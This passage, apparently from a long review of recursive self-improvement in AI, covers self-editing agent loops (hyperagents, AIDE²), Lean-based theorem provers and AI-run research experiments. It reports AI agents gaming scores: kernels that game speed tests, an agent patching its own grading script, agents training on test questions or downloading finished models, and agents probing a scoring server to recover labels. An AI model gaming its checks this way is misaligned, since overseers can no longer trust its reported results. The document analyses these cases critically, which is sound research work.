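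Some of the evolved editors' new habits would be useful in almost any field. One wrote a program to record each generation's scores and check whether they were rising. Another kept notes on why changes had worked. It noted that generation 55 was the most accurate at predicting paper decisions but rejected too many papers, while generation 64 was more balanced but less accurate, and it suggested combining the two. Two generations later, it noted that a correction had gone too far and the agent was accepting 94% of papers.

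This is direct evidence that a loop produced a better improver, but the size of the gain is misleading. The starting program again scored zero because of its output format, so much of the 62-point gain may come from the evolved editor's success in fixing the format. Each editor got the same number of rounds, but an evolved editor can make more model calls per round, within a time limit. When people supplied a strong existing grader as the starting program, an evolved hyperagent working for 200 rounds raised accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56.1% to 60.1%.

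The advantage also shrank with time. After 200 rounds with self-editing on, the evolved hyperagents reached 64% accuracy and the original ones 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Earlier experience had given the evolved agents a head start, but the original agents could learn much of the same along the way. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

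### AIDE²: eight days of automatic rewriting

According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco AI, a company that builds AI research agents, announced its AIDE² system in July 2026 as the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works. Weco's fuller account, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), appeared in September and describes a loop in which one research agent rewrites another.

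The agent being rewritten receives code and a score to improve, and proposes changes until it has spent a fixed amount of money. Its practice tasks involve training models, finding good solutions to programming contest puzzles, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. It sees only public scores while it works, but the outer loop grades it on private data. A rewrite replaces the current version only if its average private score is higher. Each version has the same budget, so a rewrite cannot score higher just by spending more.

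The loop started from AIDE₀, a stripped-down version of an older Weco agent. In eight days, it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, the last two at steps 63 and 85. The private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human, the production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself. Chance alone would produce about four, and two repeat runs produced only two and four. Four benchmarks that weren't used to choose the rewrites provide much better evidence. The ± figures are standard errors, which indicate how much the averages might vary by chance.

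| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest puzzles) | MLE-Bench (model training) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting code) | FML-Bench (research code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| AIDE-human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

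AIDE₈₅, the final version, clearly improved on AIDE₀, even at weather forecasting, which was unlike any of its practice tasks. Its advantage over AIDE-human, the product of two years of engineering, is less consistent. The two are practically level on FML-Bench, and the difference on MLE-Bench is about the size of the expected error. AIDE₈₅'s biggest lead relative to the error is on ALE-Bench, but AIDE-human did no better there than the stripped-down AIDE₀, so it was not a high standard to beat. Most of the gains had appeared by step 47, and only the ALE-Bench score clearly improved after that.

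The accepted changes are sensible engineering. AIDE₀ always works on its highest-scoring solution and puts its entire history into most of its prompts. AIDE₈₅ divides its attempts among five broad strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution so far. It also replaces the full history with a short summary, which by the end of a run makes prompts about seven times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts leave more of a fixed budget for new attempts.

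### Did AIDE² produce a better improver?

Srikanth and colleagues call their process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the loop edits next. However, the rewritten agents never do the editing. AIDE-human made all 99 proposals using Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents under test used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. In the eight-day run, therefore, an agent designed by people improved another agent of a similar design, much as AlphaEvolve improves programs that do not then run AlphaEvolve.

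Srikanth and colleagues tested a handover in what they call the ignition test. They made AIDE₄₇ the starting agent and ran the outer loop with two editors, AIDE₄₇ and AIDE-human. Each editor had three runs of 50 steps. AIDE₄₇ finished with an average score of 0.780 and AIDE-human with 0.782. AIDE₄₇ reached roughly its final level after 20 steps instead of 40, but scores varied too much between runs for three per editor to show which was better, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

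The ignition test is well designed for comparing improvers because each improves the same starting agent over the same number of steps. However, it compares the new agent's editing only with that of the agent that made it. The test never used AIDE₀ as an editor, so it does not show whether AIDE₄₇ edits better than this ancestor. That would be an easier standard to meet. Comparing the two would show whether gains in research skill carry over into editing, even if the engineers' version is still just as good an editor as AIDE₄₇.

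### Gaming the score, and the price of checking

A loop that edits code to raise a score may find changes that raise the score without improving the code. About a quarter of the working rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current version on the public scores. Without the private data, the loop would have counted them as improvements.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested for this kind of gaming with kernels, the type of routine that AlphaEvolve sped up for Gemini. Each agent tried to make kernels faster in an isolated speed test, and the researchers then put the results into real training programs. They counted a kernel as gamed if it passed the speed test by more than 2% but crashed or lost over half of its speed advantage in real use. The share of gamed kernels fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 32% for AIDE₈₅, compared with 39% for AIDE-human. With only 38 cases, the difference between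 the last two is about three kernels. The drop from AIDE₀ to AIDE₈₅ is larger, and nobody had selected the agents for gaming less, but the experiment does not show which changes caused it.

One of AIDE₈₅'s changes affected scoring. The private scoring script for one task crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the agent added a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the test instead of exploiting the fault. The patch may well be harmless, but it could raise an agent's grade without making it better at research, and an agent that can repair its own test could also weaken it.

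Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator, the test data and the choice of parents outside the code that hyperagents could edit. They also ran the agents in an isolated environment without general internet access. They acknowledge that hiding the final tests does not stop an agent from gaming the practice scores.

Checking a rewrite costs far more than proposing it, because every new agent has to carry out a whole set of research tasks several times. For AIDE², Weco's spending limits allowed up to $875 per agent for the final tests alone on three of the four benchmarks: 100 runs on ALE-Bench and 66 on MLE-Bench at $5 each, and three on WeatherBench at $15 each. Srikanth and colleagues say the extra runs needed to settle the ignition test would be prohibitively expensive.

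Smaller improvements also take more runs to detect, because random error falls with the square root of the number of runs. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many. AIDE²'s seven accepted rewrites raised the score by about 0.011 each on average, and differences of 0.004 to 0.007 were too small to distinguish from noise. If later gains keep shrinking, the loop will either need more runs for each decision or accept more changes that scored well by chance. Such changes also leave unnecessary code in the agent. AIDE₈₅ contains a rule for avoiding solutions with unusually lucky scores, but when the researchers replayed it on the final benchmarks, it had not changed any choices.

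### Editing weights instead of code

An agent can also change its model's weights by writing its own training material, as SEAL does. Zhou and colleagues classify SEAL as self-updating because the model writes its own updates. SEAL is closer in form to recursion than AIDE²'s eight-day run, where a separate agent made the changes. SEAL's training also rewards the model directly for writing useful updates, whereas the DGM relies on the assumption that practice at programming improves its editing.

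However, the model controls less of the process in SEAL, because it writes material for a fixed training rule, while a hyperagent can replace its whole method of editing. Changes to weights are also harder to inspect. A person can read a new rule in a scaffold and remove it, but a training update changes many weights at once and may affect skills that the test does not cover. Checking each proposed update also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to train and test a model.

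### Which of these systems are recursive?

A loop is recursive in form if the changed system makes later changes. It is recursive in measured effect if a fair comparison shows that the changed system makes better changes than before. A paper's terminology does not reliably show whether its loop meets either condition. *AREX* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for a research agent that drafts an answer, rates its confidence, and accepts the answer, refines it or starts again. This loop improves the answer but does not change the agent.

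| System | What changes | Who makes the next change? | Recursive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver program | The new improver | In form, with mixed evidence of effect |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's scaffold | An agent from the archive, following a fixed routine | In form, with no direct measure of effect in coding and none found in mathematics grading |
| Hyperagents | The parts that perform tasks and edit | A hyperagent from the archive | In form, and in effect over one 50-round test |
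| AIDE², eight-day run | A research agent's scaffold | AIDE-human every time | Neither |
| AIDE², ignition test | The same scaffold | AIDE₄₇, after a single handover | In form, with an inconclusive effect |
| SEAL | A model's weights | The updated model, through a fixed training rule | In form, for one part of the procedure |
| AREX | An answer | The same agent | Neither |

Whether AIDE² is self-improving depends on whether the editor counts as a separate system. If the "self" is the entire two-loop program, it could be called self-improving, since one part of it made another part better. But the improvements were never applied to the editor, so they could not have sped up the run.

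### Frozen models and fixed benchmarks

A sceptic could argue that none of these scaffolds can take a system very far, because every edit comes from a model whose weights do not change, and the loop eventually runs out of better ways to use that model. The benchmark also limits improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu describe improvement against a fixed evaluator as convergent, and once agents score close to the maximum, researchers can no longer use the scores to tell which agent is better at editing its own code.

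The model limits how much a better scaffold can help, but that limit may not be close. Srikanth and colleagues tested their scaffds with several models on ALE-Bench, spending at most $20 per run. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with AIDE₈₅, while Claude Fable 5, a much more expensive model, scored 1,796 with AIDE₀, so a better scaffold helped more on that benchmark than a better model. Some of the benefit came from fixing an obvious defect, because 48 AIDE₀ runs in these tests stopped early when their prompts became too long for the model to read. On MLE-Bench, the new scaffold made no clear difference to the performance of Fable 5, the strongest model tested there.

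AIDE²'s success with weather forecasting shows that skills can transfer to tasks not used for selection. But the loop had no access to those results, so it could not select rewrites for forecasting skill. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting future systems generate new tasks as they improve and change how they select and evaluate agents. This would remove the limit imposed by a fixed benchmark, but the system would then help set the standard by which it is judged. Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator fixed in their own experiments partly to prevent gaming.

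## Formal mathematics and algorithm discovery

An agent that edits its own code can raise its score without getting better at its intended task. Formal mathematics largely avoids this problem because a computer can check a formal proof completely. A system that trains on its own proofs doesn't have to judge them itself, so if self-training can produce large gains outside board games, it is most likely to do so in mathematics.

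The difference between self-training and recursive self-improvement is unusually clear in mathematics. A system can become excellent at proving theorems through self-training without changing how people build AI. But some mathematical discoveries are faster algorithms, which engineers can use directly in the software that trains the next model.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", for example, a user can write a function that takes a proof of "P and Q" and returns its two halves in the opposite order. The kernel confirms that the function's output is always a proof of "Q and P".

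People rarely write long proofs at this level of detail. They use tactics, short commands that each carry out one step of the argument. Lean displays the current assumptions and remaining goals, and updates them after each tactic. Proving a theorem is therefore a bit like playing a single-player game in which the assumptions and goals are the position, a tactic is a move, and the player wins when no goals are left.

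Lean also lets users mark a gap with the placeholder "sorry" or add axioms, so a careless setup could accept a proof that assumes what it should prove. To prevent this, AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, runs a separate final check that each proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025).

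### AlphaProof's training

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to Lean, but it starts from a pretrained network instead of random moves. The network, which has three billion weights, first learns to predict text from a large collection of code and mathematics. It then learns to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a human-written library of mathematics in Lean.

AlphaProof then needs problems to practise on. Unlike games of Go, which all start from the same empty board, each proof starts from a different statement, and people have written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language. The researchers therefore trained a version of Gemini to translate problems into Lean, starting with about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. They enlarged this training set with a method modelled on STaR, in which Gemini translated problems that already had an expert version and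 a fast version of AlphaProof tried to prove the two versions equivalent. When it succeeded, Gemini's translation was added to the training set. The translator eventually turned about one million problems into 80 million Lean statements, including many versions of the same problem.

Many of these translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the main competition for school students, the translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, with one attempt at each. The errors did little harm to training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

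A scheduling program assigns the problems and chooses at random whether AlphaProof should look for a proof or a disproof. It favours problems that are new or that the system solves only sometimes, and it allows more search for those that have resisted earlier attempts. The network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search like AlphaZero's explores the options. The search values a tactic at

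Q = γ^(L − 1)

where L is the estimated number of steps left, counting that tactic, and γ is a constant below 1. If γ were 0.9, a tactic that finished the proof would be worth 1, the start of a five-step finish 0.66, and the start of a ten-step finish 0.39.

When a tactic splits a goal into several smaller ones that all need proofs, L counts only the longest branch. Suppose one tactic leaves two goals that need three and seven steps, while another leaves two that need five each. Both leave ten steps, but the even split scores better because its longest branch is shorter. The rule encourages AlphaProof to break a problem into pieces of similar difficulty, and the search then prioritizes the unproved piece that looks hardest.

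Lean checks the results, and training makes the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs more likely. As in STaR, failed attempts contribute nothing. This phase used about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for 20 days. Translating the problems to create the practice material took even more computing, about 100,000 TPU-days.

### Practising for a single problem

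AlphaProof trains further on the hardest problems. For each one, Gemini writes variants, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and the most promising become starting points for more. This produces hundreds of thousands of distinct variants. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on them and on the original problem, using the same learning procedure as before. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning because it happens after the main training, when the system already has the problem it needs to solve.

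They tested AlphaProof on 258 past Olympiad problems, leaving out geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

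Practice on variants clearly helps, but solving about 15 percentage points more of the Olympiad problems took a thousand times as much computing (500 TPU-days instead of 12 TPU-hours).

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. Each of its solutions took two or three days of training on variants of the problem, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

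Other systems soon did better. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that an experimental model had scored 35 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for gold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean and under the contestants' time limits. Two systems that do use Lean, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). By 2026, attention had shifted from competitions to research. In May, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on other open problems.

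### A conjecturer and a prover

AlphaProof practised on 80 million statements derived from problems that people wrote. A prover that practises on a fixed set like this eventually solves the easier statements and learns almost nothing from the rest. At one point during training in *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), only 131 of 2.5 million attempted proofs of the remaining statements were correct.

Their Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) uses one language model in two roles, a conjecturer that writes new statements and a prover that tries to prove them. Each round has four steps:

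1. The conjecturer receives a statement that the model has already proved, with its proof and a lemma, or smaller result, that the proof uses. It writes a related statement.
2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each new statement and at each unproved statement from the original set.
3. Lean checks the attempts. The prover trains on its correct proofs, except those of statements that it proves at least half the time.
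4. The conjecturer trains on new statements that the prover proved in one to eight of the 32 attempts, as long as the proof used the lemma.

The last step, like the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero, is meant to keep the problems barely within reach. But a conjecturer could make a statement hard by making it long and messy. Dong and Ma therefore discard the 20% of selected statements with the lowest ratio of shortest proof length to statement length. They also give more weight to statements that resemble the unproved ones in the original set, so that the conjecturer doesn't settle on a single topic.

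In one example, STP's conjecturer generalised the inequality 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)², for x between 0 and 1, to 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every positive whole number n. The new version is harder, but a similar technique proves it.

STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, its main training set, at some point during training. The previous best result from plain expert iteration, which trains only on the given statements, was 13.2%. That result came from a different model, so the conjecturer may not account for all of the improvement. Dong and Ma also compared the two methods more fairly in Isabelle, another proof assistant, by continuing both from the same partly trained models. STP again proved more statements with the same number of attempts. The prover found proofs for at least 47% of the conjectures, so it had far more successful proofs to learn from.

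The advantage was smaller on problems outside the training set. With 3,200 attempts per problem, STP solved 65.0% of a set of school competition problems, compared with 54.9% for a DeepSeek prover trained from the same model with ordinary reinforcement learning. On university-level problems, STP solved 23.9% and the DeepSeek prover solved 22.0%.

*LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures still tend to cluster around certain topics and that training can become unstable as the mix of problems changes. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) studies when this kind of self-play can enlarge the set of theorems a system can prove. Most earlier theory covers zero-sum games, whereas a conjecturer and a prover have different jobs but help each other. The conjecturer has to keep finding statements whose proofs help the prover prove other theorems, and rewarding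 difficulty alone cannot guarantee that.

STP is still self-training, because the model cannot change the thresholds, filters or learning rule. But the model writes many of its own practice problems, whereas those in AlphaProof's main training came from people and a translator.

### What the proof checker leaves open

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement has the intended meaning. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The rule (a − b) + b = a therefore fails when b is larger than a, and a translator that overlooks this can turn a true theorem into a false statement.

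A faithful translation can also preserve a mistake in the original problem. Dong and Ma examined 20 LeanWorkbook statements that STP had failed to prove. Sixteen were accurate translations, but only seven were provable. The unprovable statements often came from problems that had left out an assumption. From this small sample, they estimated that even a perfect prover could solve only 39% to 69% of the whole set.

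A bad translation matters more when someone claims a new theorem. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has not checked the argument in the paper that mathematicians are trying to understand.

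The kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem is important. Another of STP's conjectures states that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. This is true but of little interest, because the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma think it may still be useful practice because it connects algebra with number theory.

A problem's usefulness as practice is easier to measure than its mathematical importance, because researchers can test whether a prover improves after training on it. Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems draw on a fixed set of known concepts, while research mathematics also requires inventing new ones. They leave open how an AI system could learn mathematical taste. Chen, Wang and Qu deliberately exclude a similar question, whether a system's objective is still the right one, from their classification of self-improving systems.

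### From faster multiplication to faster training

Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Computers can sometimes save multiplications by rearranging the arithmetic. Computing a² − b² directly takes two multiplications, but the equivalent (a + b)(a − b) takes one. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. His scheme also works when each entry is itself a matrix, so the savings compound. Multiplying two 8 × 8 matrices this way takes 7³ = 343 multiplications instead of 8³ = 512, a third fewer, although it takes more additions.

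DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) turned the search for matrix multiplication schemes into a single-player game, which an AlphaZero-style program learned to play. Each move adds a multiplication, and the program wins when its multiplications combine to give the exact product, with a higher score for fewer moves. For 4 × 4 matrices, applying Strassen's scheme twice takes 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47, but it works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found one with 48 that works for real and complex numbers.

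AlphaTensor learned by self-training to search for faster ways to multiply matrices. People could use a faster method to train other AI systems, but whether they do is a separate question from how AlphaTensor learned.

The 1% cut in Gemini's training time did not come from the new schemes. If it came entirely from the kernel that AlphaEvolve made 23% faster, that kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could save. Savings beyond that would have to come from other parts of the process.

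Suppose AlphaEvolve or its successors could find another 1% in every round. After n rounds, the training time would be

Tₙ = T₀ × 0.99ⁿ

where T₀ is the original time. It would halve after ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 rounds, or nearly six years at one round a month. The outcome depends heavily on whether later savings grow or shrink:

| Saving per round | Effect on training time |
|---|---|
| 1% every time | Halves after 69 rounds |
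| 1% at first, then a tenth larger each round | Halves after 22 rounds |
| 1% at first, then a tenth smaller each round | Total saving never reaches 10% |

A single saving of 1% does not show whether later savings will grow, shrink or stay steady. They might grow because shorter training helps a company build models that are better at finding the next saving. They might shrink because engineers and agents find the easy improvements first. Savings could stay steady even if AlphaEvolve had improved, so only a comparison of its earlier and later versions could show whether it had.

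### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, according to a Scientific American report cited in The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

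It is still uncertain how much of this is correct. Only about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to a late November Infobae article, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the collection raw research data and warns that some results without Lean proofs may contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

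OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign in one argument had also invalidated two papers that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 others. Errors can spread easily through a collection like this because many of the manuscripts build on each other.

A correct proof may be of little interest. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and just one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* states more generally that a Lean proof does not establish that a result is new or important.

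It is also unclear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specialised, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspected the model had. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has taken over part of the work of choosing research questions in mathematics, although Buzzard's small sample suggests that it does not always choose well.

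Publishing the manuscripts would not be recursive self-improvement, even if every one were correct and important, because it would change neither the model that proved the theorems nor the procedure for building its successor. Training OpenAI's next model on the proofs that Lean had accepted would be self-training. Recursive self-improvement would require the results or the model's own research to improve how OpenAI builds models, and the successor to be better at making further improvements.

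On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain hard problems. This claim is closer to computing than most of these results. A disproof would mean that faster algorithms exist, but they may be faster only on inputs too large for any real computer to handle. Training a neural network also consists mostly of matrix multiplication, not the search problems in the hypothesis. AlphaEvolve's kernel is a far less surprising discovery, but it saved time in a real training run.

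### Does skill at proofs carry over to AI research?

Learning to prove theorems could still matter indirectly if it also makes a model better at AI research. Some companies expect something like this. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that companies see the combination of machine learning's insights and mathematical precision as "the key to general intelligence" (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026).

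Mathematics and AI research both involve long chains of reasoning in which a single mistake can ruin the result. Researchers in both fields have to divide large problems into parts, try special cases and abandon approaches that don't work. Some AI research is itself mathematics, such as deriving a learning rule or showing that a faster kernel gives the same output as the old one. AlphaProof also used its proof skill directly in AI development, by checking translations that helped train Gemini to supply it with practice problems.

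Some evidence also suggests that skills transfer between neighbouring fields. In Absolute Zero, practice on computer programs alone raised a model's mathematics score by 15 points. OpenAI's Jerry Tworek said in 2025 that the reinforcement learning system behind the company's Olympiad model had also helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a ten-hour programming contest. His example shows that one training method works in several fields, but not that a model trained on proofs becomes a better programmer. Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI methods, asked how far OpenAI's results would transfer to other sciences.

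AlphaProof's results suggest that transfer can be weak even within mathematics. With the largest budget, it solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The translator had also been much less accurate in combinatorics, translating 33.3% of the sample problems correctly, compared with 81.3% in algebra. Combinatorics may be harder for such systems. But if AlphaProof did badly there because it had fewer good problems to practise on, then its skill in algebra did not make up for that shortage, and AI research is much further from algebra than combinatorics is.

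AI research also lacks a check as reliable as Lean. An experiment can take days, random variation can hide its result, and a method that works for a small model may fail for a large one. A proof is either valid or invalid, so a prover gets little practice judging whether a small, noisy improvement is real. Research mathematics has some of the same difficulty when proofs are written in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that, for a set of ten research-level problems, correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

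The case for transfer is therefore strongest for tasks with exact answers, such as designing an algorithm or checking that code does what it should, and much weaker for choosing experiments and interpreting ambiguous results. Even for the exact tasks, a general-purpose model may be good at both mathematics and AI research because of its size and broad training, so its mathematics results do not show how much the proofs contributed.

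To test directly whether skill at proofs carries over to AI research, researchers could train one copy of a model on proofs and another copy, with the same amount of computing, on an unrelated skill. Both copies would then try to improve the same training code within the same budget. If the copy trained on proofs found larger improvements, and the result held for other starting models and research tasks, the skill would have carried over. OpenAI has not released the model behind the 722 manuscripts, so outside researchers cannot test it this way.

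## AI systems that run AI research experiments

AI agents already do much of the work of AI research, even though the field has few checks as reliable as Lean. In a typical project, researchers choose a question, design and run experiments, judge the results and decide what to do next. Agents can do some of these steps and leave the rest to people. For example, an agent may work for days without help but depend on people to choose the question and the measure of success before it starts. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that most studies of automated AI research have this form, with agents trying to improve a fixed, narrow score.

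### Autoresearch, a loop small enough to read

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project does this kind of research with a few short files. An agent edits one of them, which contains a small language model and the program that trains it. The model trains for five minutes, and a separate program that the agent may not change scores how well the model predicts unfamiliar text. If the score improves, the change stays, and the agent then tries something else. The agent can alter almost anything about the model and its training, but a person writes the instructions and supplies the data and the scoring program.

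Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training. The same changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. The second result is more useful because a company would want to search for improvements on models that are cheap to train and apply them to expensive ones.

AI systems that run research experiments are weakest at deciding what to try next. *Rehearse* (2026) describes a "confidence cliff," in which an agent's choices become more committed and less reliable as its successes accumulate. It proposes adding a step in which a judge compares several possible changes with the results of similar past attempts and sends only the most promising one to training.

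### Post-training by agents

A newly trained language model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training uses selected examples and rewards to make it useful. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do this work. Each agent gets a small model, a benchmark to improve on and ten hours with one high-end AI chip. In the March 2026 results, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the assistant versions that the models' developers released. Agents sometimes beat the developers' versions on a single skill, such as calling software tools. Some also cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished assistant instead of training one.

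Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, used a much larger model and gave their system several weeks. The system, built at Amazon, post-trained a 30-billion-weight model from Nvidia's Nemotron family for a public competition in solving logic puzzles. People supplied working code for preparing data, training the model and testing it. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from that code. One left the method unchanged, to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven tried different kinds of change, such as a new mix of training data. Another agent then summarised the results, and a controlling agent rewrote the search plan for the next round.

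The final model scored 0.86 on the competition's public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry. It ranked eighth out of about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026. The code that people supplied already scored 0.80.

During the search, the agents relied on a development score that they could calculate themselves. It tracked the leaderboard well for two rounds and then came apart from it:

| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
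|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, where the model looked weakest. Its development score on these puzzles rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When agents gave the puzzles less weight in training in a follow-up, the development score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. Weakness on equation puzzles was evidently not limiting the leaderboard score, so the controlling agent next asked for changes that might lower the development score while raising the leaderboard score, such as a better balance between types of puzzle.

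Shi and colleagues present this as a discovery in which the loop changed what it counted as evidence. But people had already written permanent instructions for the controlling agent to treat the leaderboard score as decisive and a gap between the two scores as important information. The system still did useful research when it found the gap, traced it to one type of puzzle and changed its plan. The last improvement, from 0.85 to 0.86, is small, and the team ran the campaign only once. Because leaderboard scores guided the search, they were also not an independent test of the final model.

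### Can a weak model supervise a stronger one?

Anthropic has tested automated researchers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose a question about supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one. The weak model labels a set of examples, with many mistakes, and the strong model trains on those labels. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

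PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. With a teacher accuracy of 60%, a student accuracy of 75% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

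The comparison gave the agents an advantage. The two researchers only tuned published methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked. Some agents trained many copies of a model from different random starts and kept the one that happened to score best. Agents also found that they could work out the correct label by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

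Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' ideas on new data. The best one also worked for checking mathematics and computer code, while the other worked only for mathematics. When they tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it raised performance by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they adapted the idea badly, but a discovery made on small models may also be of little use for large ones.

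People chose the question, the data and the score. They also gave each agent a different broad direction to explore, which led to faster progress and a better final result. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training. But in preliminary tests, agents did worse when people prescribed a fixed sequence of steps.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 human researchers

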